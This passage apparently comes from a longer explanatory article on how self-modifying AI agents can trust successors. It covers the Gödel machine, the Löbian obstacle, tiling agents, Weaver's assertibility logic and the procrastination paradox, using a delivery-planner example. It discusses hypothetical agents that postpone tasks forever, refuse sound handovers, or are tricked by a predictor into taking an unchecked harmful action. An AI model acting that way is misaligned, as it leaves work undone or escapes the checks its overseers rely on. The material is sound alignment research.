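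1. The searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques, each of which writes a proof line by line. A technique can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what it reads in the machine's memory. It therefore cannot add an invalid step.
2. A technique can also write a candidate rewrite, which is a program called *switchprog*.
3. A checking routine compares the last line of the proof with a fixed pattern, the target theorem. This states that at a certain time t, running *switchprog* has a higher expected utility than continuing with the present code.
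4. If the line fits the pattern and time t has not yet passed, the machine waits until t and runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The searcher divides its time by giving each technique a starting probability, which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^(−i), for a number of steps equal to 2^i times that probability. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. If some technique can find a proof quickly, the whole search takes at most a constant multiple of that technique's time. But for a technique 100 bits long, the constant can be around 2^100, or about 10^30.

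The target theorem also avoids the spurious counterfactuals of the five-and-ten problem, because it contains no "if" sentence about the machine's own action. Schmidhuber instead takes a description of the machine's memory at time t, sets one bit to 1 or to 0, and compares the expected utility of the two resulting states. Both states are well defined even if the machine's code already determines which will occur.

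### What the optimality theorem claims

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that the machine is not greedy, even though it adopts the first rewrite it can prove useful. The alternative to a rewrite is to keep running the present code, which would go on searching and might find something better. The target theorem therefore compares the rewrite with everything that search would find later.

Suppose the delivery system is a Gödel machine that has found its seven-hour rewrite, but one more hour of searching would produce a rewrite that does the job in five hours. Continuing to search would then take six hours in total, so the target theorem for the seven-hour rewrite is false, and a machine with sound axioms will not prove it.

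This makes the target theorem strong but hard to prove, since a proof has to bound what the machine's own search would achieve if it continued. The result is optimal only relative to the machine's axioms, utility function, resources and initial search method. The machine ignores any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that humans could do little with such an improvement either, but engineers often adopt unproven changes because they worked in tests.

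The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. This is enough when a finite calculation can settle which option is worth more, because a system that proved the wrong answer could also do the calculation and contradict itself. But a comparison over an unlimited lifetime may not reduce to a finite calculation, and a consistent system can prove false statements of that kind, so the guarantee then requires soundness. By Gödel's and Löb's theorems, the machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent or sound, so the guarantee is available to its designer but not to the machine.

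People often asked Schmidhuber what stops a later rewrite from being destructive. He answers that the machine makes its first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful for all the later ones it leads to. But to prove this, the machine has to reason about rewrites that don't exist yet.

### Trusting a planner without predicting it

The delivery system needs a new planner because its current one cannot find good routes in time. If the system could predict every route the new planner would choose and prove each one acceptable, it would already have done the new planner's work. It therefore has to approve the new planner on more general grounds.

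Researchers at MIRI use the term Vingean reflection for judging whether a successor can be trusted without predicting its particular actions. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed how hard it is to write a character much more intelligent than the author. For example, someone who could predict every move of a champion chess program could play as well as the program. People who can't predict its moves still expect it to win, based on what they know about how it selects them.

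For an agent that acts on proofs, the obvious general reason to approve a successor is the successor's standard for action. If the new planner will choose a route only after proving it acceptable, and its proofs are reliable, then every route it chooses will be acceptable, and the old planner does not need a list of them.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the old and the new planner both reason in a formal system T. Each takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal G, which is the delivery of every parcel by evening. Building the new planner is itself an action, so the old planner needs a proof that building it achieves G. It can try to construct one as follows:

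1. From the new planner's code, it proves that if the new planner takes an action a, then T proves the sentence "if the new planner takes a, then G".
2. It also proves that the new planner, once built, will take some action.
3. It follows that if it builds the new planner, there is some action a which the new planner takes and for which T proves "if the new planner takes a, then G".
4. If that sentence is true, G follows at once, because the new planner does take a. But the old planner has shown only that the sentence is provable.
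5. It does not know which action a will be. It therefore needs a principle that covers every action: if T proves "if the new planner takes a, then G", then that sentence is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle for a given action only if it already proves the sentence "if the new planner takes a, then G".

The attempt therefore succeeds only if the old planner can already prove, for every action, either that the action would achieve the goal or that the new planner will never take it, so the old planner must still do the work it was meant to delegate.

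The problem is worst for bad actions. Suppose one route leaves 40 parcels in the depot, and the new planner drives a route exactly when it finds a proof in T that driving it would achieve G. The old planner can easily prove that this route fails. To approve the new planner, it must also prove that the new planner will never drive the route, which means proving that T contains no proof that driving it would achieve G. But no consistent system of this kind can prove that a particular sentence is unprovable in that same system. A fixed limit on proof length would remove the obstacle, but checking every text within the limit would take the old planner at least as much work as the new planner's search.

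This failure is called the Löbian obstacle. It occurs even when the successor has no defects, and the old planner would refuse to build even an exact copy of itself.

### Does the obstacle affect the Gödel machine?

Some rewrites of a Gödel machine avoid the obstacle. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the best policy is to press a lever forever, but the machine's initial problem solver is still in a long set-up phase that yields no reward. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever. If the rewritten machine only presses the lever, none of its later decisions depend on a proof, so the original machine can calculate the result directly.

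The obstacle appears when the rewritten machine will itself make further rewrites. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. A faster search would find later rewrites sooner, which is good only if those rewrites are improvements. The machine knows that it will make a later rewrite only if its axioms prove that the rewrite is useful. To count this in favour of the faster searcher, it has to infer from the existence of such a proof that the rewrite is in fact useful. This is the same inference from "provable" to "true" that the old planner could not make.

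The obstacle makes a Gödel machine keep its old code when a better version is available, but it doesn't make the machine adopt harmful rewrites. The machine might still approve a faster searcher for another reason, such as axioms that limit the harm any later rewrite could do. However, it can't rely on the general reason that later rewrites will come with proofs. The answer that each rewrite is provably good for all later ones therefore describes what a target theorem would have to establish, without showing that the machine can prove it.

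### Handing over to a weaker system

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so an agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be the weakest system in which a planner can do its job. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂.

Suppose the first planner reasons in T₃ and builds a successor that reasons in T₂. The proof goes through as before until it needs the principle that whatever the successor's system proves is true. For T₂, this principle is an axiom of T₃, so the planner can approve its successor. The later handovers go as follows:

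| Handover | Present planner's system | Successor's system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₃ | T₂ | approves |
| 2 | T₂ | T₁ | approves |
| 3 | T₁ | T₀ | approves |
| 4 | T₀ | T₀ | refuses |

After three handovers, the planner cannot approve any successor strong enough to do the job. Its logic is also weaker, since the first planner could prove that T₀, T₁ and T₂ are consistent, while the last cannot prove even that T₀ is. The planner would lose this logical strength even if each rewrite made it faster.

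A planner that starts at a higher level still runs out of levels eventually. If it started a million levels up and rewrote itself once a second, it would run out in less than twelve days. A planner that used the combined axioms of all the levels T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on could approve a successor at any level, but that successor would be at a particular level, say the 5,000th, and would have only 5,000 handovers left. An engineer could add new levels, but each time the engineer would be vouching for the planner's reasoning, which is what the planner was supposed to do for its successor.

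### Ways round the descent

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drafted a paper on agents that can approve successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals. They called these agents "tiling" because each one repeats the pattern of the one before. More generally, a property tiles if it persists because agents that have it do not want to change it in themselves or their successors. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing the draft, claims that technical methods can avoid the Löbian obstacle but only partly answer the puzzles behind it.

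The mathematician Nik Weaver replied to the draft in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013). He summarises these methods as two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents. Each agent can justify activating the next, and none is weaker than a level chosen at the start. One construction uses an endless descending sequence of formal systems, each supporting trust in the next. The other, parametric polymorphism, gives all the agents the same system and adds a number κ whose value the system does not specify.

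In a simplified version, the shared system T has an extra axiom for every formula φ: if T proves φ(κ), and κ is greater than 0, then φ(κ − 1) is true. κ keeps Löb's theorem from applying directly, because T proves a statement about κ and the agent may conclude only the same statement about κ − 1. The axioms are true whatever whole number κ stands for. When κ is 0, they are trivially true, because their condition that κ is greater than 0 is not met. Everything T proves is therefore also true when κ is 0, which makes the axioms true when κ is 1. The same argument leads from 1 to 2, and so on.

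Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong during the κ steps that start with its own. The first agent acts at step 1 and needs a proof covering steps 1 to κ. Its successor, acting at step 2, will have proved that nothing goes wrong from step 2 to step κ + 1. The first agent can rely on this only with κ − 1 in place of κ, which covers steps 2 to κ. It completes its proof by checking step 1 itself. The successor can approve a third agent in the same way, so the proof system never has to get weaker.

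However, the agents prove only that things will go well for some unspecified number of steps. This works for a goal such as "never damage the parcels", which an agent can check one step at a time. It works less well for a goal that some agent must eventually achieve. With such goals, related forms of self-trust lead to the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves the task to the next.

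*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* also lists problems that the draft leaves open. One is that logical proof is monotonic, meaning a new premise never invalidates an existing proof, whereas new evidence can lower a probability. If a successor proves that a route is safe, that proof still holds when the first agent adds what it knows. But if the successor concludes only that the route is 95% likely to be safe, the first agent may have evidence that lowers the figure. Later tiling results for expected utility address this problem. Another problem is that an agent with limited computing power cannot search for the best possible successor, but accepting any that is good enough is too weak a standard. The post describes the Gödel machine's criterion for switching programs as underspecified in this setting.

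### Weaver's trust paradoxes

Weaver shows that the difficulty arises even for a machine that never hands over control. Suppose that a machine may take some action only once it has verified a sentence A. In each of the following cases it has apparently good reason to act but cannot:

- It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the machine's own system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows how the check will turn out.
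- It proves that a proof of A exists, but the proof is too long for anyone to write out.
- A says that something holds for every number n, and the machine has proved that each separate instance is provable.
- It has proved that A is either true or provable.

A partial remedy is to let a proof that A is provable license whatever A licenses. The machine could then act on its assistant's report and on the proof that is too long to write. It still could not act in the case about every number n, because "each instance is provable" is not the same as "the general statement is provable". It also could not act on the either-or statement, because it cannot derive either half from it.

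Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some system could always move from "each instance is provable" to the general statement. Weaver proves that no consistent system with computable axioms and enough arithmetic can. The move fails for the statement that the number g does not code a proof of a contradiction in the system. If this is true for a given g, the system can prove it by a finite check. If it is false, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including this statement. The system can go through this argument itself, so it proves that every instance is provable. If it could then move to the general statement, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do.

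### Assertible but not proved true

Weaver's solution is to add a new predicate to the system, "A is assertible", meaning that A has a perfect rational justification. Its rules include the following:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- If "A implies B" is assertible and A is assertible, then B is assertible.
- A statement about all numbers is assertible exactly when each of its instances is.

The system also has axioms stating that its main axioms are assertible. It lacks the reverse of the first rule, the principle that if A is assertible, then A is true. Adding this principle would produce a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, then by the first rule it is assertible, but L says that it is not. So L is false. If every assertible sentence were true, then L would not be assertible, since it is false. But this is what L says, so L would also be true.

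With these rules, the system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and each inference from assertible sentences yields another assertible sentence. It also proves that every instance of its consistency statement is provable, so it can conclude that its consistency is assertible. Gödel's theorem still prevents it from proving that it is consistent.

Weaver then adds a rule of conduct, under which the statement that A is assertible licenses any action that A licenses. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine infers that A is assertible and can act. If each instance of a general statement is provable, each is assertible, and so is the general statement. If A is either true or provable, it is assertible in either case.

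The rule about conduct permits a step that the logic does not. Anyone who adopts the rule must already trust the system, and consistency is not enough to justify that trust. For example, Peano arithmetic remains consistent if we add the false axiom that it is inconsistent. But if we extend this system by Weaver's method, it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every sentence is then assertible, and the rule would permit any action. Weaver shows that this cannot happen if the original axioms are true. His system must also omit the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, so it cannot assume that a sentence either is or is not assertible.

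Approving a successor that will act on its own is harder, because the first agent has to trust all the successor's future judgements at once. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to prevent the successor from acting and use it only as a theorem-proving assistant. For a self-modifying system, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

He also gives a construction for successors that do act. The first agent acts if it can prove that its action makes the statement "the goal will be achieved" true with κ₁ layers of "it is assertible that" in front of it. The second agent uses κ₂ layers, the third κ₃, and so on, and each number is one less than the one before. The first agent can prove that whatever the second proves is assertible. This adds one layer to the second agent's κ₂, which gives the κ₁ layers that the first agent needs. All the agents reason in the same formal system.

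The terms of the sequence cannot all be ordinary whole numbers, because a descending sequence of whole numbers must end. But any single proof mentions only finitely many terms. If a proof mentions κ₁ to κ₄, for example, they could be 4, 3, 2 and 1. The full set of axioms is therefore consistent. Weaver accepts that this solution is nonstandard and thinks that the problem as stated probably has no standard one. The agents also never prove that the goal will be achieved, only that this is assertible many times over.

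### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

Löb's theorem applies to any notion of proof, knowledge or belief that satisfies four conditions, which Ahrenbach (2024) lists in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*: self-referential sentences exist, the agent believes whatever follows by modus ponens from its beliefs, it believes every theorem, and whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it. Logicians call the last condition positive introspection, and it corresponds to the inner necessitation rule for provability.

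Ahrenbach shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief meet all four conditions if the agents they describe can consider sentences about themselves. These logics also require an agent's beliefs to be consistent or its knowledge to be true, which, together with Löb's theorem, leads to a contradiction. He therefore drops positive introspection. To keep belief tied to evidence, one of his two logics requires that an agent believe a statement only if it considers it possible that it knows the statement. The other has a weaker version of this requirement.

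In the resulting logics, an agent can believe that its belief in a sentence would be correct without having to believe the sentence. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust for an agent that relies on proofs. But such an agent cannot drop positive introspection. If it believes exactly what T proves, each belief has a proof that T can verify, so positive introspection holds whether or not the designer wants it to. The logics may suit agents whose beliefs are less strictly tied to proof, but Ahrenbach does not show how such an agent would approve a successor.

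These logics also have a problem with knowledge. They keep the rules that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. Let S be the sentence "the agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, then S would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know S. We have now proved S, so S is a theorem. But the agent knows every theorem, so it knows S, which is a contradiction. This argument, which philosophers call the knower paradox, does not use positive introspection. So dropping that condition may prevent a contradiction for belief, but preventing one for knowledge would also require dropping one of the other rules or the self-referential sentence.

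### Building the reasoning in a theorem prover

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tried to implement some of this reasoning in software. Their paper *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015) uses the theorem prover HOL4, a program that helps users write proofs and accepts only steps that follow from its rules. HOL stands for higher-order logic, a formal system in which statements can refer to properties and functions as well as individual objects.

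Fallenstein and Kumar wanted HOL4 to move from "this sentence is provable in HOL" to the sentence itself. Löb's theorem rules this out for HOL alone, so they assumed that a certain very large kind of infinite set exists, an assumption that HOL cannot prove. This let them construct, inside HOL, a model of HOL, which is a mathematical structure in which every sentence provable in HOL is true. They also had to ensure that a sentence means the same thing in the model as it does outside, so that a proof that the sentence is provable would be a reason to accept it.

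This is a working example of one step down the ladder, like a planner in T₁ that trusts one in T₀. The extra assumption makes the outer system stronger than the one it trusts. To avoid running out of levels, Fallenstein and Kumar extended the method to model polymorphism, a counterpart of the construction with κ. Model polymorphism is meant for verifying systems that can replace themselves, and it requires an infinite hierarchy of such large sets. A user who doubted the assumptions would have no reason to rely on the approvals.

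### Do practical systems need such proofs?

In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one reader objected that a proof-based agent is only one of a vast number of possible models of a self-improving AI system. The reader's other examples were the Chinese economy, which in a sense improves itself, and a chess program that adjusts how it values positions according to which settings win more games. The reader saw no reason to think that results about one model would apply to the systems people eventually build, and suggested waiting until the form of those systems was clearer.

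The post acknowledges that its agents are very unlike realistic AI systems, and compares the work to asking how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess. An answer would not provide a practical chess program, but someone who couldn't answer the question would not understand the problem well enough to write one. A reply in the comments adds that a precise model is useful partly because people can state exactly what is wrong with it. These arguments support studying simplified models in general, but they do not show that proof is the right feature to keep in a simplified model of self-modification.

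A more specific argument for proof is that errors accumulate over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of a catastrophic mistake, the chance of getting through 100 rewrites safely is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 0.1% per rewrite, the chance falls to the same 37% after 1,000 rewrites. According to the post, statistical tests are therefore unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to how a system represents its goals. Proof doesn't add a new risk with each rewrite, because if the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true after any number of steps.

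The calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that nobody can undo a mistake, which isn't always true. Schmidhuber describes his earlier success-story algorithm, which keeps a self-modification only if rewards have come in faster since, and otherwise reverses it. This catches many errors without proofs, as does the now common practice of testing rewrites on benchmarks. But it works only if the damage shows up in the rewards and leaves the system able to reverse the change. The argument for proof is therefore strongest for rewrites of the code that measures success or restores old versions. Even there, a proof cannot remove the risk that the axioms misdescribe the hardware or the goal, a mistake that would affect every rewrite at once.

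Another commenter proposed keeping the top level of the system fixed. In this design, the algorithms for thinking and deciding never change, the goal is part of the decision algorithm, and only a database of beliefs can grow. The system then cannot wreck its own reasoning by overwriting it. But the commenter noticed that the goal makes sense only in terms of the system's beliefs, which can still change. If the goal is to deliver every parcel, a change in what the system counts as a parcel changes what it does, even though the code for the goal is the same.

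Another reader of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* pointed out that a universal computer has fixed rules but can simulate a machine that rewrites its own. If the top level of a planner can run any code it writes, keeping the top level fixed guarantees little about the code that makes the plans. Restricting what it can run would give a stronger guarantee but might limit what the planner can learn to do. Schmidhuber similarly complains that earlier general problem solvers, whose proof searchers could not change, could never remove the slowdown those searchers caused. He puts that slowdown at typically far more than a factor of 10^1000.

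Another comment in the thread questions whether editing code should be treated as a special case. A system that learns will act differently later, even if its code stays the same. If it can plan its own learning, it has to judge whether the new information will improve its decisions. A delivery planner that spends an hour studying traffic before choosing routes is relying on choices it has not yet made.

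## Deciding whether to leave a task to a later self

An agent that can approve successors also has to decide what to leave to them. Suppose the delivery system finds a wrong address in its customer database. It has to correct the entry at some point, but it has no parcel for that customer and no deadline. Waiting does no harm if a later version will make the correction, so the system tries to work out whether one will.

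Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a simple version of this kind of choice. An agent's only goal is that some version of it presses a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. Suppose it presses the button unless it can prove that a later version will. This seemingly sensible rule can lead every version to wait, so that none ever presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who always plans to do a chore later.

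### With a deadline of three steps

Suppose the button stops working after step 3, and call the versions of the agent at the three steps A₁, A₂ and A₃. We can work out what each does by starting from the end:

1. A₃ has no successor that could press the button in time. If its proof system is sound, it finds no proof that one will, so it presses the button.
2. A₂ can work this out, so it waits.
3. A₁ can work out what both of the others will do, so it also waits.

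Backward induction works for any fixed deadline, but the agent achieves its goal only at the last possible moment. With a deadline of a million steps, it would press the button only at the millionth. The method also requires a lot of calculation. *Vingean Reflection*, a post on open problems from a MIRI workshop, points out that the agent must plan for every later contingency before it can choose its first action. An agent that hands over to a more capable successor cannot plan this way.

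If A₁ trusts its successor's proofs, it can reach the same conclusion with less work. A₂ will either press the button or have a proof that A₃ will, so A₁ can conclude that some version will press it without knowing which. The conclusion is true because A₃ has no later version to leave the task to.

### With no deadline

Fallenstein and Soares formalise the choice for an agent that presses the button by default. A component called the suggester can propose a different action, together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes the proposed action. Pressing the button has a utility of 1, and waiting has the utility of whatever the successor then does.

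Let T be the formal system that both versions use. Suppose T includes a trust principle, which states that whatever the successor proves in T is true. T can then prove each of these lines:

1. The successor has the same code, so it will either press the button or find a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
2. If it presses the button, the result is worth 1.
3. If it finds a proof, then by the trust principle waiting really is at least as good as pressing, so the result is again worth 1.
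4. Waiting now is therefore at least as good as pressing now.

If the suggester finds this proof, the agent waits. The next version has the same code and is in the same situation, so it finds the same proof and waits too, and no version ever presses the button.

Let V be the value of waiting. If the successor also waits, waiting now is worth the same as the successor's waiting, so V = V, which is true whether V is 1 or 0. With a deadline, the last version's action fixes the value for all the earlier ones. Without a deadline, the agent can assume that V is 1 and never meet a contradiction. A comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares the argument to an induction with no base case.

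Letting the agent wait only if waiting is strictly *better* than pressing prevents this here, because no result is worth more than 1. The rule fails if each version also gains 0.1 by spending its step on other work. A version that trusts its successor then expects 1.1 from waiting and 1 from pressing. Every version therefore waits, and each gets only 0.1.

### Consistent but unsound trust

By Löb's theorem, a system with this trust principle about its own proofs is inconsistent, so it can prove any statement, including that waiting is justified. However, the paradox also arises in consistent systems.

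Suppose each version has its own formal system, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on without end, and each system proves that the next is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on tiling agents includes a consistent sequence of this kind. But the systems in such a sequence cannot be sound, as the button problem shows:

1. Version n waits if it finds a proof in Tₙ that a later version will press the button, and otherwise presses it.
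2. Tₙ proves that version n + 1 will either press the button or find a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a still later version will.
3. Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. It follows in Tₙ that some version after n presses the button.
4. Version n finds this proof, if it searches for long enough, and waits.
5. The same is true for every n, so no version presses the button and every system in the sequence has proved something false.

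The argument requires that arithmetic can describe the sequence, which is true of any sequence that a program could generate.

T₁ proves the falsehood that some version presses the button. It can also run through the program of any particular version and prove that this version does not press it. But a proof has finitely many lines, so it can rule out only finitely many versions this way. There is always a later version that might press the button, so T₁ never contradicts itself.

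*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that describes this failure more precisely. If each system in an endless sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, a version can press the button at a step numbered with one of these extra numbers, which no actual agent ever reaches.

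An agent's self-trust can therefore be free of contradictions and still lead it to false conclusions about its successors. An engineer who suspects this of the delivery system could ask it when the address will be corrected. The system may be able to prove that a later version will correct it, but for any given date it can also prove that no version will have done so by then.

### Too much trust and too little

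Now suppose that T is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, without the trust principle. The Löbian obstacle then prevents the agent from proving line 3, so it cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and warn that a method for removing it must not bring the paradox back.

An agent that trusts its later selves too little does tasks now that it could safely leave for later, and keeps its old code when a better version is available. *Vingean Reflection* describes an extreme case in which an agent with a strict safety requirement destroys itself because it can't prove that it will be safe in the future. An agent that trusts its later selves too much accepts successors readily but may never finish a task because it keeps putting it off. This can be hard to notice, since each decision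 to wait looks harmless and comes with a proof that every version of the agent accepts.

Tests therefore have to check whether the delivery system trusts its successor too little, by refusing to hand over to an exact copy of itself, or too much, by repeatedly postponing a correction that some version must eventually make. Passing only one of these tests is weak evidence of good judgement, since an agent that always trusts its successor passes the copy test and one that never does passes the correction test.

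### Which forms of self-trust avoid the paradox

*Vingean Reflection* calls the unsound sequence "Marcello's Waterfall", after Herreshoff, and lists a modified version, the consistency waterfall, among the designs that avoid the paradox. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) constructs a sequence in which each system proves only that the next is consistent. System Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

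If ZFC is consistent, no number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Tₙ can prove this for its own n by a finite calculation, and so proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this for every n at once, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. Fallenstein shows that without this restriction the whole sequence would be inconsistent.

To show that the sequence is consistent, Fallenstein first supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Some number n then codes the contradiction, so the extra axiom of Tₙ has no effect and Tₙ is just Peano arithmetic. Only finitely many systems come before Tₙ, and ZFC can prove them consistent. ZFC therefore proves that if it is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC can do this only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too,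 and so are all the later systems. Their extra axioms are then true, so the systems are sound.

Proving that the next system is consistent is enough for a goal such as "never destroy the world", if a program can check whether the world has survived up to any given time. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that the world would always survive, but the world was destroyed at some step. Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that the world was destroyed at that step, so it would be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can trust Tₙ₊₁ about this goal. The argument does not work for the button, because no finite check could refute the claim that some version will eventually press it.

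Parametric polymorphism, the construction with an unspecified number κ, also avoids the paradox. Suppose an agent may wait only if it proves that a later version will press the button within κ steps. Whatever the system proves about κ must also hold when κ is 0. This claim is false when κ is 0 because no later steps remain, so the agent finds no proof and presses the button now.

The problem remains when a system uses probabilities instead of proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and co-authors designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle is subject to the paradox in almost the same form. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds a similar failure with reflective oracles, which answer questions about the probable output of programs that may themselves consult the oracle.

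In that version, let bₙ be the probability the oracle gives to the claim that version n or a later one presses the button. Version n must press if bₙ₊₁ is less than 1, and otherwise may press or wait. Suppose some bₙ were less than 1. Then bₙ₊₁ would also be less than 1, since it leaves out one chance to press. But version n would then have to press, which would make bₙ equal to 1. So every bₙ must be 1. The versions are therefore all free to wait, and if they all do, the oracle gives probability 1 to a press that never happens.

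| Form of self-trust | Successors it can approve | Result in the button problem | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard axioms without a trust principle | None on the strength of unseen proofs | Presses at once | Rejects harmless rewrites |
| Finite ladder of systems | A limited number | Presses when no levels remain, if not before | Runs out of levels |
| Endless sequence, each system proving the next sound | Any number | May never press | Proves falsehoods |
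| Endless sequence, each system proving the next consistent | Any number, for suitable goals | Presses | Must change its system at every handover |
| Parametric polymorphism | Any number, for suitable goals | Presses | Trusts a copy about later decisions but not the present one |
| Reflective oracles | Any number | May never press | The oracle's answers can be wrong about the button |

### Does the trouble come only from infinity?

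One commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubted that anyone could pass a task on forever in real life, and asked whether the paradox came from infinite time rather than from self-trust. Other decision problems also go wrong when an agent can wait as long as it likes.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step, while the agent loses a fixed amount of utility per step to maintain it. If the reservoir starts with 4 units and the agent loses 1 unit per step, emptying it after three steps yields 32 − 3 = 29 units, and waiting for a fourth yields 64 − 4 = 60. Waiting another step always yields more, so an agent with unlimited time never empties the reservoir and keeps losing 1 unit per step forever.

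But the two problems differ because the reservoir has no best time to stop. Whatever time the agent picks, waiting longer would yield more. In the button problem, pressing at once gives the full utility of 1, and the agent rejects this because it has a false belief about its successors. Infinite time lets that belief persist, but it doesn't make the right choice hard to find. A reply in the discussion points out that a person sees immediately that the agent should press the button. A method of self-trust that doesn't reach this conclusion fails to capture how people reason about the case, which is a reason to doubt its other conclusions. The commenter accepted that this clarified the problem but still found infinite situations too unlikely to worry much about.

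A realistic agent would often have some reason to act soon. If it had a 1% chance of breaking down between each step and the next, the value V of always waiting would have to satisfy V = 0.99V. The only solution is V = 0, so the agent could no longer assume that waiting was as good as pressing. Discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits, has a similar effect. Fallenstein suggested limiting agents to utility functions in which sufficiently late actions make little difference. Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting can turn a comparison of two plans into a claim that a finite check could refute if it were false. Agents using the sound sequence can therefore approve successors for discounted goals.

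This repair restricts what the agent can value. The discussion of reflective oracles raises the question of whether there is any number of years after which it would be almost as good for a flourishing civilisation to end as to continue indefinitely. Anyone who thinks there is no such number would have to reject this kind of utility function. A fixed deadline avoids that restriction, but somebody has to choose the date, and the deadline does not help if each later version of the agent can move it.

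Agents can also pass on responsibility when time is finite. *Vingean Reflection* considers an agent that faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself take an action in the same situation. The agent knows that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe, so it could save time by copying the action instead of proving it safe itself. One commenter objected that a perfect predictor could then tell the agent that it was about to take some harmful action. The agent would infer that it had proved the action safe and take it, although no version of the agent had ever checked. The commenter concluded that for every decision, some particular version must have done the checking. The author then added the condition that the copy must have decided on its own, or at least that any chain of copies imitating one another must end with one that did.

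## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

An agent has to forecast a plan's results to score it, and the forecast can change those results. Suppose the delivery system warns its 100 drivers about delays on the ring road. If it forecasts a delay of d minutes, 100 − 5d of them still use the road, and each van on the road adds 0.2 minutes. The actual delay is then 0.2 × (100 − 5d) = 20 − d minutes. If the system forecasts no delay, all 100 vans use the road and the delay is 20 minutes. If it then forecasts 20 minutes, no vans use the road and there is no delay. The system could alternate between these two forecasts forever, even though a forecast of 10 minutes would be correct.

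A fixed point is a forecast that comes true after everyone has responded to it. The system can find the one here by solving d = 20 − d instead of correcting its last error, but some forecasting problems have no fixed point.

### A map that nobody can get right

Suppose someone has to map the final course of a road that is still being built. The builders will see the map and want to prove it wrong, so if it shows the road passing east of a hill, they will build to the west, and vice versa. No accurate map is possible, even if the mapmaker knows everything about the builders.

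The mapmaker might try giving a probability instead. Suppose the builders go west if the map gives east a probability above 1/2, and east if the probability is below 1/2. The true probability of east is then 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the map is wrong in both. A probability of exactly 1/2 is accurate only if the builders toss a fair coin when they see it. If they always go the same way at 1/2, every probability the map could give is wrong.

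### Why a complete self-model does not fit

Even when an accurate forecast exists, the agent may not have enough memory to compute it. A memory of N bits can be in any of 2^N states, and recording which one takes all N bits. An agent that stored an exact description of its own memory would have no space left for the roads or the parcels. It can shorten the description when the contents follow a pattern, but it can't do this for every possible state.

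Quining gives an agent its complete source code, which is much less than a complete self-model. The code can be short and fixed while the contents of memory keep changing. The code also doesn't directly show what the agent will do. The obvious way to find out is to run it, but if the agent decides by running a copy of itself, that copy runs another copy, and no run ever finishes. The same thing happens when two agents try to predict each other by running each other's code.

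A practical self-model therefore has to leave things out. The delivery system's ten-hour estimate is one such model, since it doesn't include the individual steps.

### What happens when AIXI predicts its own actions

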